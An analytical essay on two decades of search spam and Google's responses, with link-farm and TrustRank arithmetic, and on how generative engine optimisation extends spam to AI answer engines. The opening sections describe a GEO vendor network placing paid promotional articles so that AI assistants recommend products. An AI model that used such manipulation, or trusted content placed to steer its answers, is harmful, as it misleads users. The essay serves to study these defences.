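# What two decades of search spam predict about ranking systems flooded by generative models

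## Why ranked lists attract spam

Search spam is content, links or behaviour made mainly to gain a rank that an item would not otherwise earn. It turns up wherever software ranks pages, videos, songs or products for people who will look at only the first few. The practice is about as old as commercial web search. By 1996 site owners were loading pages with hundreds of irrelevant words so that search engines would list them, and a newspaper had already named the trick "spamdexing". Search engine optimisation (SEO) is the wider trade of changing pages or links to rank higher, and much of it is legitimate.

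A ranker is any system that orders items for a user or a query. Companies that run rankers can resist spam in two broad ways, by judging the item itself or by judging where it came from. Language models now write fluent pages for very little money, so it is important to know which approach will keep working.

### From crawl to answer

A search engine does most of its work before anyone types a query. Google describes three stages. In the first, crawling, programs find pages, mostly by following links from pages they have already visited, and download them. In the second, indexing, software analyses the text, images and video on each page, groups pages with similar content, and picks one page to represent each group. It stores that page along with facts such as its language and country. Google says its index holds hundreds of billions of pages. In the third stage, serving, the engine finds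 indexed pages that match a query and orders them by relevance and estimated quality, using hundreds of factors, including the searcher's location and device. A page can drop out at any stage, and low quality is a common reason.

Google doesn't accept payment to crawl a site more often or rank it higher. A business that wants a better position therefore has to change the evidence the ranker relies on, either by making a better page or by faking the evidence. Google's 2020 post *Why keeping spam out of Search is so important* defines spam as techniques that mimic the signals of quality without supplying the quality.

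A recommendation feed starts from a person instead of a query. Software gathers candidate items, often ones that resemble what the person has already watched or that similar people liked. It then ranks them by how likely it predicts the person is to click on, watch or buy each one. The person's response becomes data for later predictions. Feeds rely heavily on behaviour where web search relies on links and words, which is why spammers who target feeds buy fake plays, clicks and ratings.

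An AI answer engine retrieves web pages and has a language model write one answer from them. According to Google, a model in AI Overviews (the summaries above its ordinary results) and AI Mode (its conversational search) first turns the question into several related searches. A question about fixing a lawn full of weeds might lead to one search for the best herbicides and another for removing weeds without chemicals. Google's ordinary ranking systems fetch pages for those searches, and the model writes a response from those pages, with links to some of them.

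The old ranker still selects the text from which the model writes. A page in eighth place, which few people would have opened, can now supply a sentence of the answer, and the reader sees a recommendation without seeing the alternatives. Schwartz (2026), in *November 2026 Google Webmaster Report*, reported that AI Overviews appeared on 80% of Google searches. Generative engine optimisation (GEO) means changing or placing content so that answer engines cite it or recommend what it promotes. Laboratory experiments have shown that rewriting a page can make it more visible in such answers. Google's spam policy used to mention only its search systems, but in May 2026, according to Gizmodo, the company extended it to cover attempts to manipulate AI responses.

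### The spammer's sum

Most spam is a business, and one line of arithmetic covers the decision to go into it:

**expected gain = (expected visits × profit per visit) − (cost of content + cost of placement + cost of replacement)**

Expected visits depend on the rank a page reaches, how many people search for its subject, and how long it survives. Profit per visit may be a fraction of a cent from advertising or a large margin on a fake handbag. *Search + Seizure* (Wang, Der and colleagues, 2014) followed 52 campaigns in the counterfeit luxury market over eight months and described search manipulation as a way to acquire targeted traffic. Placement means getting content where a ranker will count it, through domains, links, accounts, hacked servers or a paid slot on a respected site. Replacement is the cost of rebuilding whatever the defenders catch. For an answer engine, the equivalent of a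 visit is a reader seeing the product named.

Generative models change the content term most. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), which compared fine-tuned models with trained human writers, priced 100,000 words of raw machine text at $3. A thousand articles of a thousand words each would then cost $30. If a visit earns one cent, each article pays for itself after three visits, leaving aside placement and replacement. Human writers charging one cent a word would cost $10,000, and each article would need a thousand visits. Machine text therefore makes it worthwhile to cover subjects too obscure to justify a writer's time.

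Producing content still takes more than generating text, though. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), a study of cybercrime communities, found people using language models to fill blogs in bulk, hoping that scale would make up for lower returns on each unit. These people reported mixed results and a lot of human work to keep their sites from being ranked as low quality. Google's policy on scaled content abuse (2024) prohibits producing many pages mainly to manipulate rankings, "no matter whether content is produced through automation, human efforts, or some combination".

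Placing spam on platforms has not become easy in the way that writing it has. For *GEOHunter*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ordered two articles promoting a fictitious company from a Chinese GEO vendor, then traced the accounts that published them to a network of 3,755 accounts on three platforms. On Bilibili, a video platform that also hosts articles, the network's core accounts published 2.8 times as many promotional pieces in 2025 as in 2024. Most of the growth came from extra accounts. The number active in a year rose from 349 to 850, while output per account rose only from 54 pieces to 62. (The crawl covered only surviving accounts, so the real growth may have been smaller.) Somebody has to register or buy those accounts. AI agents may make this easier too, but a platform can make it harder again with identity checks or waiting periods, and it has no similar control over how easily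 text can be generated.

How easily spammers can replace what a defender removes depends on what it is. They can rewrite a deleted article with almost no effort, but a new domain or account lacks the history of the one it replaces. How often spammers have to replace things also roughly indicates how much pressure they face. Wang, Savage and Voelker infiltrated a botnet of compromised websites that manipulated search results, and reported in *Juice* (2013) that it was modest in size and had low churn, unlike the botnets that send e-mail spam. They took this as a sign that its operator faced little pressure.

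Search engines also have limited budgets for fighting spam. In *VEX-Bench*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) used seven language models to build a set of 5,880 misleading articles, and found that having an AI agent check one cost between 3 and 169 times as much as generating it. They studied misinformation, and plenty of spam contains no false statements, but the cost gap still rules out verifying the claims on every page. Even before chatbots arrived, Google was finding more than 25 billion spammy pages a day.

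### Goodhart's law and two kinds of defence

In the 1970s the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once policymakers use them for control. Goodhart's law is usually shortened to the claim that a measure stops measuring well once it becomes a target. The keywords meta tag is an example. It is a line of code, invisible to visitors, in which a site owner lists a page's topics. Early search engines used the list, which was a fair guide to the content while owners had no reason to lie. Once owners learnt that the tag affected rank, they filled it with popular words unrelated to the page. In September 2009 Google said that it did not use the tag for ranking. Links were harder to fake, but PageRank, Google's method of counting them as votes, gave owners a reason to fake them too.

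This is one reason Google will not describe its spam-fighting techniques in detail. Secrecy only delays spammers, because they can publish many variants of a page and watch which ones rank higher.

A quality classifier is a model that rates an item as good, poor or spam based on its content or presentation. The best-known example is Google's 2011 Panda update, which targeted content farms (publishers that mass-produce cheap pages aimed at popular queries). A simpler example is a filter that marks down pages for repeating a phrase unnaturally often.

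A provenance signal is evidence about who made or published an item, how it was made, or who vouches for the source. Google uses one when it presumes that a new page is about as good as the rest of its domain. An account's publishing history is another, and Tang and colleagues want AI companies to give it weight when they rank articles from platforms where anyone can post.

Goodhart's law applies to both quality classifiers and provenance signals, but quality classifiers are more exposed because they score qualities of text that language models can now produce easily. Even in 2020, Google conceded that its language systems could not identify a poor page from content alone, because such a page may contain all the right words. Provenance signals rely on things that take longer to build, such as a reputation or another publisher's trust, but spammers can still rent, buy or steal these. Google's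 policies describe casino pages on an elementary school's expired domain, pages that hackers insert into working sites, and advertisers who place articles on a trusted host to benefit from its standing. Google introduced its site reputation policy against the last practice in March 2024, according to The Next Web's *Google stops demoting EU publishers under its spam policy from Sunday*. Whether provenance signals will outperform quality classifiers therefore depends on how hard reputation and trust are to acquire and how quickly a ranker stops rewarding them after abuse.

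### Spam waves and responses, 1998–2026

Google is the dominant search engine and spammers' usual target, so its updates make up most of the chronology. Since November 2021 it has kept a public list of named updates with their dates and durations. The list separates spam updates from core updates, which change ranking broadly. The first three spam updates of 2026 each took less than three days. The fourth took nearly two weeks (Southern, 2026, *Google Completes September 2026 Spam Update After Nearly 14 Days*). A core update followed in November, and *The Panda-Style Update Happened* (Taylor, 2026) compares it to Google's 2011 Panda update.

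| Date | Spam | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | Repeated and hidden keywords | Google launches with a ranking method that also counts links |
| Nov 2003 | Keyword stuffing | Google's Florida update |
| Jan 2005 | Links in blog comments | Google proposes the "nofollow" tag, which denies a link ranking credit |
| 2006 | Doorway pages, built only to funnel searchers elsewhere | Google removes BMW's German site from its results |
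| Feb 2011 | Content farms | Google's Panda update |
| Apr 2012 | Bought links and link farms | Google's Penguin update |
| 2012 | Videos with misleading titles and thumbnails | YouTube begins to favour watch time over clicks |
| 2014 | Private networks of blogs that exist to link to a client | Google removes whole networks from its index |
| Aug 2022 | Pages written for search engines instead of readers | Google's first "helpful content" update |
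| Mar 2024 | Mass-produced pages, many of them machine-written | Policy on scaled content abuse; a core update lasting 45 days |
| Nov 2024 | Third-party pages on trusted sites | Google widens its site reputation policy |
| Mar 2026 | Paid articles aimed at AI assistants | A Chinese national broadcast exposes a GEO service; a regulator's campaign follows |
| May 2026 | Manipulation of AI answers | Google adds it to its definition of spam |
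| Aug 2026 | Third-party pages on trusted sites | Google stops applying site reputation penalties for users in Europe |
| Oct 2026 | Several kinds | Google completes its fourth spam update of the year |
| Nov 2026 | Templated pages | Templated sections of sites lose visibility in a Google core update |

### Whether a defence held up

An update that clears spam from the results in March may have no effect by Christmas. To say that a defence held up, one needs to know whether it cut the spammer's gain, for how long, how much it harmed honest publishers, and what the spammers did next. Announcements of success tend to leave out the last two. In the formula, a defence cuts the gain if it lowers visits or profit, or raises one of the three costs.

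Google scaled back its site reputation policy in Europe because it harmed honest publishers. According to a report carried by Euronext, EU monitoring showed that the policy demoted news media and other publishers whose sites included content from commercial partners. Google's *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026) then ended the penalties' effect on results for users in the European Economic Area from 30 August. For those users, the affected part of a site may instead come to rank independently of the rest. The penalties remain in place elsewhere.

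The Chinese network shows why the spammers' next move matters. The March 2026 broadcast had used ranked product lists as its example. Tang and colleagues found that the share of the network's core Bilibili placements with titles advertising a ranking fell from 50% in December 2025 to 18% in September 2026, while the share with titles phrased as a buyer's question rose from 14% to 22%. The number of accounts publishing each month did not fall after the broadcast. The titles alone don't show whether this was evasion or a change in what clients wanted to buy. Either way, a classifier built to catch ranked lists would have recorded a large drop in spam over those months, even though the campaign was still running.

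Answers to all four questions are rare because search companies publish few measurements that others can check. Google lists its updates but gives no figures for their effect. Much of the record therefore comes from outside studies, which tend to cover a single botnet or one trade in counterfeit goods, and from firms that track rankings by sending automated queries. Google's spam policies forbid these queries without its permission. The trackers' data has also become less trustworthy. *User First Intelligence* (2026) cites trade-press reports that Google has served altered result pages to suspected trackers since September 2026. The reports give the share of altered pages as 8.0% for one tracker and, according to Ahrefs, a company that sells SEO tools, 5% to 20%.

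Outside studies can still correct the mistake of treating changes in search results as improvements. *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (2025) ran the same queries in October 2023 and March 2024 and found that, for the average query, only 35.7% of the original addresses still appeared. Google completed three core updates and two spam updates during the study. Average domain quality hardly changed, although the average could hide larger shifts for some kinds of query.

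## Links as votes, link farms and trusted seeds

Links are the oldest provenance signal in web search. When someone with no stake in a page links to it, they are vouching for it, and the page's owner can't produce that endorsement by rewriting the text. Spammers responded to PageRank by creating links themselves, first on their own pages and later on other people's.

### How PageRank works

PageRank gives every page a score that depends on the scores of the pages linking to it. A link from a high-scoring page counts for more, and a page that links to many others splits its vote among them. The score of page p is

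**r(p) = c × [sum of r(q)/out(q) over all pages q that link to p] + (1 − c)/N**

where out(q) is the number of links on page q, N is the number of pages on the web, and c is a constant called the damping factor, usually 0.85.

The formula describes an imaginary surfer who never stops clicking. With probability 0.85, the surfer follows a random link on the current page. Otherwise the surfer jumps to a random page on the web. A page's PageRank is the share of time the surfer spends there. The scores add up to roughly 1, so on a web of N pages the average score is about 1/N. Each score depends on other scores, but a computer can start by giving every page the same score and apply the formula repeatedly until the scores barely change.

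Researchers at first considered PageRank highly resistant to spam, because changing a few links in one corner of the web barely affects the scores. Its weak point is the last term, which gives every page (1 − c)/N from random jumps, even if no other page links to it. The amount is tiny, but a spammer who can easily create pages can collect it many times over and use links to direct it all to one page.

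### What a link farm gains

A link farm is a group of pages created to link to a target page and raise its score. *Link Spam Alliances* (Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina, 2005) calculates how large that gain can be. In its model, a farm has one target page, which the spammer wants people to find, and k boosting pages. Each boosting page links only to the target, and the target links back to all of them. L is the score that comes from links outside the farm, such as one the spammer has planted on a forum.

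Call the target's score p and the combined score of the boosting pages b. The boosting pages receive their random jumps, plus whatever the target passes back:

**b = k(1 − c)/N + cp**

The target receives the boosting pages' votes, the outside votes and its own random jumps:

**p = c(b + L) + (1 − c)/N**

Putting the first equation into the second and solving for p gives

**p = [(1 − c)(1 + ck)/N + cL] / (1 − c²)**

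Suppose that c is 0.85 and the farm has 1,000 boosting pages and no links from outside. The numerator is 0.15 × 851/N, or about 127.7/N, and the denominator is 0.2775, so the target scores about 460/N, or 460 times the average page's score. Much of this comes from the target's links back to the boosting pages. If the target linked to nothing, its score would be only 127.7/N, because the surfer would leave the farm after reaching the target instead of returning to the boosting pages.

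Each extra page adds about 0.46/N to the target's score no matter how large the farm is, so doubling the farm almost exactly doubles the score. The limit is the spammer's time and budget for domains and hosting. Spammers can also pool their farms. If the owners of two 1,000-page farms remove the targets' links back to the boosting pages and link the two targets to each other instead, each target's score rises to 851/N.

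A link farm built for the highest possible score has a recognisable shape that a search engine can look for. One method is to look for unusually large groups of pages with exactly the same number of links. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina noted that this often misses irregular farms, which more sophisticated spammers build by giving up a little score. A link-pattern detector therefore has the same weakness as a quality classifier, because the spammer controls what it examines.

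### Trust from vetted seeds

*Combating Web Spam with TrustRank* (Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen, 2004) keeps most of the PageRank formula but changes where the random jumps land. The surfer jumps only to a small set of seed sites that a person has vetted. Trust spreads from the seeds along links and shrinks at every step, so a site many links from the nearest seed receives little.

This takes away the farm's free income. None of its pages is a seed, so every term containing (1 − c)/N disappears from the equation for the target:

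**p = cL / (1 − c²)**

L now means the trust that leaks in from outside, and k has dropped out. A farm with a million boosting pages scores no more than a farm with one, and both score zero if no trust reaches them. Farming still helps, because with c at 0.85 a farm turns each unit of leaked trust into about 3.1 units for its target, compared with 0.85 for a page on its own. But one boosting page is enough for that, so the spammer gains nothing by making more pages and does better to look for better links. The change works because TrustRank doesn't treat all pages alike. A theorem on false identities shows that scoring rules that treat all pages alike can be inflated in this way.

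TrustRank assumes that good pages seldom link to bad ones, but Gyöngyi and colleagues knew of exceptions. Spammers post links on unmoderated message boards. They also build "honey pots", pages that offer something useful, such as copies of Unix documentation, but contain hidden links to spam. People who link to these pages unknowingly pass trust to the spam.

To test the method, Gyöngyi and colleagues used everything that AltaVista, then a major search engine, had indexed by August 2003. They grouped several billion pages into 31 million sites. To find candidate seeds, they ran PageRank with all the links reversed, which favours sites from which one can reach many others. Many of the top sites were spam, because spammers had copied the entire Open Directory, a catalogue of the web edited by volunteers. The researchers took the top 25,000 sites and discarded those that no major directory listed,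 which left about 7,900. They inspected the first 1,250 by hand and kept 178. Each of these was run by an identifiable organisation, such as a government office, a university or a company, which made the site less likely to turn into spam.

They then sorted the 31 million sites by PageRank into 20 buckets, each holding 5% of the total score. The first bucket contained 86 sites and the last contained 5 million. Gyöngyi examined 50 sites from each bucket. Of these 1,000 sites, 748 were usable, and 135 of those were spam. They also sorted the sites by TrustRank into a second set of buckets of the same sizes.

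With PageRank, spam made up almost 20% of the usable sample in the second bucket and 50% in the ninth and tenth. With TrustRank, there was virtually no spam in the top five buckets, though it became more common further down and reached 31% in the eleventh. TrustRank moved spam sites from the second PageRank bucket down seven buckets on average and left most reputable sites about where they were.

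This improvement disadvantaged obscure sites. More than 13 million sites had no incoming links, so they got no trust whether they were good or bad. If a search engine had accepted only sites in the top ten TrustRank buckets, 86% of the accepted sites in the sample would have been good, but it would have excluded 45% of the good sites in the sample. The experiment also measured spam built to beat PageRank, before spammers had any reason to adapt to TrustRank. It shows that the method removes the advantage of size, but not how much trust spammers would have obtained once they tried to get it.

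*Topical TrustRank* (Wu, Goel and Davison, 2006) showed that TrustRank favours subjects with many seeds. If the seed list contains more sports sites than image-processing sites, a spammer who tricks one sports site into linking to a spam page may get that page ranked above a legitimate page about image processing. Popular subjects tend to have more seeds, and they also attract more spammers. The paper proposed calculating trust separately for each topic and combining the results. The best version of this method cut spam among the top-ranked sites by as much as 43.1% compared with TrustRank. The paper also warned that a spammer might take over an expired domain that was still on the seed list.

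Seeds can help find farms as well as rank pages. For each site, Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina calculated ordinary PageRank and a second score that allowed random jumps only to known good pages. A large gap between the two means that most of a site's score comes from pages nobody has vetted. Their method picked out 25,000 sites in the same AltaVista index, and around 95% of them were the targets of very large farms. Spammers can't close this gap by rearranging the farm, which is how they can evade the pattern detectors. They have to get links from good pages.

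### Comment spam, paid links and nofollow

Even under ordinary PageRank, one good link could add more to a page's score than all of a link farm's boosting pages. Suppose a page scores 10,000/N and has ten links, one of them to a farm's target page. That link brings in 1,000/N, which the farm turns into about 3,060/N, while the farm's 1,000 boosting pages contribute only 460/N. Spammers therefore had good reason to plant links on respected sites, buy them, or insert them by hacking.

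Blogs were the easiest place to plant links because anyone could comment. On 18 January 2005, Google's *Preventing comment spam* (2005) introduced the nofollow tag, which blog software can add to every link in comments so that those links earn no ranking credit. Google said the tag was not a negative vote against the site hosting the links. Hicks (2005), in *Search Engines, Bloggers Team to Fight Spam*, reported that Microsoft's MSN, Yahoo and the blog-software company Six Apart were also backing it. In theory, comment spam would no longer be profitable if blogs used the tag.

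Some bloggers doubted from the start that nofollow would stop comment spam. Willison (2005), in *rel="nofollow"*, was optimistic, but cited Mark Pilgrim's prediction that spammers would keep posting everywhere, hoping to hit an undefended blog. Pilgrim was right that the spam would continue. Fourteen years later Google closed the comments on its own blog, and Search Engine Roundtable's *Google's Nofollow Link Attribute Didn't Help Improve Blog Comments; Sorry* (2019) observed that the tag hadn't saved them. A program that posts comments costs almost nothing to run, so one untagged link can make up for thousands of worthless ones. Checking each blog for the tag might even take more work than posting to all of them. Nofollow protected the ranker from the links it covered, but bloggers still had to clean up the comments.

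Tagging also depended on the cooperation of whoever ran the page, and a site owner who sells links does not want to tag them. In February 2011 the New York Times reported that the American retailer J.C. Penney had spent months at the top of Google's results for searches as general as "dresses" and "area rugs". An expert working with the newspaper found about 2,000 pages linking to the company, many on sites unrelated to its products. Google's staff lowered the retailer's rankings by hand, and for one luggage search it fell from first to 71st in about two hours. J.C. Penney said it had neither authorised nor known about the links, and dismissed its SEO firm.

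The case exposed a problem that PageRank and TrustRank share. A bought link looks the same as an honest one in the web's link graph, which doesn't show who paid for it. Google could see that somebody had placed links that benefited J.C. Penney, but it couldn't tell from the links alone whether this was the company, a contractor or someone hoping to get the company into trouble.

### Penguin and the disavow tool

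In April 2012 Google (2012) announced the update later known as Penguin, which lowered the rank of sites it believed were breaking its guidelines, including those with unusual patterns of links. Google expected ordinary users to notice a difference in about 3.1% of English-language queries, and in 5% of Polish ones because Polish had more spam. One of its examples was a page of garbled text whose outgoing links were unrelated to the words around them.

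Penguin was a harsh demotion that applied to whole sites. Google refreshed the list of affected sites only occasionally, so an owner who had removed every bad link still had to wait for the next refresh. The wait before the 2016 version lasted more than 700 days, according to MarTech's *Penguin 4.0*. Removing bad links was also hard because they were on other people's websites. Search Engine Journal reports that some link sellers asked for a second payment to take them down.

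That October, Google's *A new tool to disavow links* (2012) announced that site owners could upload a list of pages or whole domains whose links they wanted Google to disregard. Google intended the tool mainly for owners who had received a warning about unnatural links, and told them to try to have the links removed first.

Commenters under the announcement quickly saw the weaknesses. One suggested that a spammer could now build links freely and disown them if caught. Another called it clever to have spammers send in lists of the places they had spammed. Several said that other people had attacked them. One man wrote that the site he managed had never built a link, but that someone had aimed 1,000 spammy ones at four of its pages, and that its traffic had halved from 80,000 visitors a day when Penguin arrived. Nobody can check these stories now, and site owners who did buy links had an obvious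 reason to tell similar ones. But the method they describe was feasible, because links were cheap, anyone could point them at any site, and Google had announced that it would demote sites for having the wrong kind.

### Why Google began to ignore bad links

Google changed Penguin in September 2016. Illyes (2016), in *Penguin nay là một phần của thuật toán cốt lõi của chúng tôi* ("Penguin is now part of our core algorithm"), announced that it would update continuously and devalue spam instead of affecting the rank of a whole site. Schwartz, in *Google Penguin doesn't penalize for bad links*, quotes a further comment by Illyes that the new version "managed to devalue spam instead of demoting". The difference is easy to miss from outside, because a site that loses the benefit of fake links also drops. Search Engine Roundtable gave the example of a site that might have fallen ten pages in the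 results under a demotion but might fall only one when Google merely stops counting the links.

Ignoring bad links, rather than penalizing the sites they point to, removes the incentive to frame a competitor. Under the penalty, a business could buy bad links, point them at a rival and wait for Google to find them. The better Google became at spotting such links, the more reliably this attack would work. Now the rival loses nothing if Google spots the links, and may even rise in the rankings if Google misses them and counts them as votes.

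The price of the change is weaker deterrence. Let V be what a spammer earns if bought links go undetected, M what the links cost, q the chance that Google detects them, and D the loss from a demotion. The expected gain from buying links is then

**with demotion: (1 − q)V − qD − M**

**with ignoring: (1 − q)V − M**

As an invented example, suppose an established shop can spend $100 on links that would bring in $1,000 if they worked. Google has an 80% chance of catching them, and a demotion would cost the shop $5,000 in lost sales. If Google demotes sites it catches, the shop should expect to lose $3,900 by buying the links. If Google only ignores the links it catches, the shop should expect to gain $100, so it might as well try. A spammer with a throwaway domain has almost nothing to lose from a demotion, so the two policies have nearly the same effect on them. Demotion therefore deters mainly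 businesses with a reputation to protect, which are also the businesses a rival would most like to frame.

People in the SEO trade saw this risk immediately. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Not Concerned With Negative SEO With New Penguin 4.0* (2016) cites an SEO specialist's point that continuous updates would let spammers test their tricks faster, and it expresses more concern about new link schemes than about sabotage. Illyes had asked for examples of sites that sabotage had hurt under the new system and said he had yet to see one. His statement is weak evidence that the attacks had stopped working, because he worked for the company that made the change and was speaking within two weeks of it. The argument from incentives is a better reason to believe that they had.

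Google kept some deterrence by leaving penalties to its staff. Illyes said that they might still take harsher action against a site that was systematically trying to spam. A reviewer can look at a site's history and judge who probably placed the links, which is much harder for software to do from the link graph. Leaving penalties to reviewers seems sensible to the extent that they judge correctly, but they can examine only a small fraction of the web.

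Google may also disregard every link on a site that links out in ways that break the company's policies, as John Mueller of Google confirmed in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google May Ignore Links From Sites That Spam & Violate Policies* (2026). This hurts the trade in paid links more than catching them one at a time would. All of a seller's links can become worthless without notice, and buyers can't easily tell which sellers' links still count. Honest pages that the same site links to lose those votes too, and their owners may never learn why.

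### Links in 2025 and 2026

Google still uses links to rank pages, though it no longer describes PageRank as a simple tally of votes. The best recent evidence is the U.S. Department of Justice's *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025), notes that became a trial exhibit in the American antitrust case against the company. They list three fundamental signals of whether a page is relevant to a query: the links pointing to it, the words in it, and how long people stay after clicking on it. The notes describe PageRank separately, as a single signal "relating to distance from a known good source" that feeds into a score for the page's quality.

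Google's patent *Producing a ranking for pages using distances in a web-link graph* (2018) describes a method close to the idea behind TrustRank, although a patent doesn't prove that a company uses the method. It calls the simple PageRank equation vulnerable to manipulation and proposes scoring pages by their distance from a set of seed pages. Each link has a length, and a page's distance from a seed is the length of the shortest path between them. In one of the claims, which the blog DeepakNess reproduces, the score depends on the second-nearest seed or one further away, rather than the nearest. A spammer with a link from one seed would then gain little without a short path from another.

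PageRank is now one of many signals Google uses. PPC Land, reporting on Judge Amit Mehta's September 2025 ruling in the same case, describes it as one element of a complex quality score that relies on the content of the page. Search Engine Roundtable cautions that statements in the court papers may not describe how Google Search works today, and that some came from people outside the company. If the statements are roughly right, Google has never had to choose between provenance signals and quality classifiers, because it combines them in one score. Neither the exhibit nor the coverage of the ruling shows how heavily that score weights links.

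People still buy links. In September 2026 the owner of a site with links and guest articles apparently bought on Fiverr, a freelance marketplace, complained that the site had dropped in the results after a request to disavow links. In Search Engine Roundtable's *Google: The Disavow Tool Does Have Effects* (2026), Mueller replied that the tool works, but that disavowing a handful of links wouldn't make a site vanish from search. He suggested looking at other causes, including a recent spam update. Most sites no longer need the tool. Search Engine Land's *Google disavow link tool will go away at some point* reports that Bing has withdrawn its version and that Mueller has said Google will probably do the same one day. Practical Ecommerce's *Do We Still Need Google Disavow?* advises using the tool only after a confirmed manual penalty for links, and reports that such penalties have become rare.

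At least two of Google's four spam updates in 2026 left link spam alone. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google March 2026 Spam Update Unleashed (& Finished)* (2026) reported this of the March update, and *Google's June 2026 Spam Update*, a post by the marketing agency Creative Ideaz, reported the same of June's. Google can still police links without announcing an update, because the 2016 version of Penguin was designed to run continuously. When Google does release an update aimed at links, it warns site owners that cleaning up afterwards might not improve their position, since removing spam links can't restore a ranking that depended on them.

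## Quality classifiers against content farms

A content farm can rank well without fake links because its pages answer real queries in readable sentences, and they may sit on an established domain that honest sites already link to. To rank such pages lower, a search engine has to judge the pages themselves. By 2009, when people were publicly complaining about content farms, researchers had spent several years building classifiers for web spam. But those classifiers were designed to detect deception, and a cheaply produced article about unblocking a sink isn't deceptive.

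### How a quality classifier works

To build a classifier, people read a sample of pages and label each one good or bad according to written guidelines. Software then converts every page into a list of numbers called features, such as the length of its title or how often it repeats itself. A learning program searches for a formula that combines these features to separate the good pages from the bad ones. The formula gives any new page a score, usually the estimated probability that the page is bad.

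Spam labels are less reliable than they look, because human judges often disagree. *Adversarial Web Search*, a survey of research on search spam, cites two labelling projects in which agreement between judges was 0.45 and 0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The survey also treats spam and quality as separate questions. BMW's German site, which Google removed in 2006, was a good site even though it used tricks to rank higher. Content farms are more often poor sites that don't use such tricks, so judges looking for tricks may label them as fine.

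Somebody must then choose a threshold above which the search engine acts. Let p be the estimated probability that a page is bad, S the harm of leaving a bad page where it is, and H the harm of demoting a good one. Demotion does more good than harm when pS is greater than (1 − p)H, which means when

**p > H / (H + S)**

If wrongly demoting a page is nine times as harmful as missing a bad one, the engine should demote a page only when the probability that it is bad exceeds 0.9. Publishers and search engines will disagree about how harmful a wrong demotion is, because the engine can usually show some other decent page, while the publisher may lose its income.

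The engine's operators must also decide whether to act on single pages or whole sites. Scoring a whole site pools evidence from many pages and gives a new page a score before anyone has visited it. *Adversarial Web Search* advises against classifying whole hosts as spam or not spam, because spammers post on other people's wikis and break into working sites. Content farms add another difficulty because the same owner may publish both careful and careless articles.

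### Early tests on web spam

In *Spam, Damn Spam, and Statistics* (2004), Fetterly, Manasse and Najork proposed an early approach that needed no training. They looked for pages whose measurements fall far outside the web's normal range, because machine-made pages often differ from ordinary ones in ways that software can count. According to the blog summary *Using Statistics to Detect Search Engine Optimization Spam* (2011), they used two crawls, of 150 million and 429 million pages. They checked samples by hand and found that 8.1% of 751 pages from one crawl and 6.9% of 535 pages from the other were spam.

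In the patent application *Content evaluation* (2006), the same researchers, Manasse, Fetterly and Najork, explain some of the measurements. They describe spammers who create thousands of host names that all lead to one machine, and servers whose pages barely vary in word count. They acknowledge that social networks and hosts of personal pages can also give one address a great many names. Several of these measurements concern the machines that serve a page, so spam classification used evidence about a page's origin from the beginning.

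The team had also found spam that no grammar test would catch. *Detecting Phrase-Level Duplication on the World Wide Web* (Fetterly, Manasse and Najork, 2005) describes a handful of servers in Germany that stitched pages together from well-formed German sentences. The team therefore looked for copying by comparing five-word sequences across pages. Even after they set aside near-duplicates, about a third of pages had more phrases in common with other pages than phrases of their own. Pages with an abnormally high share of copied phrases were more likely than not to be spam. The method depends on spammers reusing existing sentences, which was the only cheap way to get well-formed ones in 2005.

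In *Detecting Spam Web Pages through Content Analysis*, Ntoulas, Najork and colleagues (2006) trained a classifier on text features. They randomly sampled 17,168 English pages from the 105 million that Microsoft's search engine had crawled in August 2004. They read every sampled page and labelled 2,364 (13.8%) as spam.

Some single features were striking but rare. Titles of 24 words or more usually belonged to spam, but only 1.2% of pages had them. Pages that repeat themselves compress well, and 70% of the pages that shrank to a quarter of their size or less were spam. Another feature measured how usual a page's wording was. For a page with k overlapping word sequences, each a few words long, the score is

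**−(1/k) × [sum of log P(g) over every sequence g on the page]**

where P(g) is the share of all sequences in the collection that are the same as g. A page of rare sequences scores high. Spam was more common at both ends of the scale, probably because repetitive pages score low and pages of random words score high. Ordinary prose falls in between.

No feature worked well alone. Compressibility, the best of them, caught 27.9% of the spam and misclassified 12.0% of all the pages. The researchers therefore combined the features in a decision tree, which classifies each page through a sequence of yes-or-no tests. They trained it on nine-tenths of the sample, tested it on the remaining tenth, and repeated this until every page had been tested. The best version combined the votes of ten trees, each new one concentrating on the pages that earlier ones got wrong. It caught 86.2% of the spam, and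 91.1% of the pages it flagged were spam.

The classifier also flagged 199 of the 14,804 good pages. At that error rate of 1.3%, it would wrongly flag more than 11 million good pages on a web of a billion pages with the same proportion of spam. The spammers in the sample also hadn't had a chance to respond to this classifier.

In the same crawl, a page's top-level domain was a much cruder signal of spam but a surprisingly good one. About 70% of sampled pages on .biz domains were spam, and none of those on .edu domains were. Anyone could buy a .biz name, while .edu names were largely reserved for American colleges.

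Catching spam is only useful if it improves search results, and few researchers had measured whether it did. One team measured this on ClueWeb09, a collection of a billion pages crawled in early 2009. Research groups had competed to search it, and on average only about a quarter of their top ten results were relevant. The team wrote a simple classifier that looked only at which four-character sequences a page contained. It scored 500 million English pages in 48 hours on an ordinary PC.

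One of the several versions the team trained needed no human labels. They ran 1,000 popular queries, beginning with "britney spears", and labelled the top ten results for each as spam without looking at them. For good examples they took 10,000 pages listed in the volunteer-edited Open Directory, so the content classifier's standard for a good page came from a provenance signal.

Filtering improved nearly every entry in the competition. The team's plain search method scored worst on the full collection before filtering, but after filtering it beat the best unfiltered entry. The next year's competition included a task to rank pages by how spammy they were. Several groups tried standard link-based methods, and none did better than the simple classifier. This is good evidence for quality classifiers over link signals, at least on a fixed collection where spammers couldn't rewrite pages after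 seeing the results.

### How Demand Media chose its articles

Demand Media, a Californian company launched in 2006, ran the best-known content farm. It owned eHow, a site of how-to guides, and a large domain-name business. The company used a formula to choose what to publish. According to a Wired article quoted in Reason's *Where Can I Donate A Car In Dallas?*, the formula started with search terms bought in bulk from search engines, internet providers and marketing firms. It then matched these terms with the keywords advertisers were paying for and with what other publishers already offered. Poynter (2009) described the company as working backwards, because it estimated each piece's revenue before anyone produced it.

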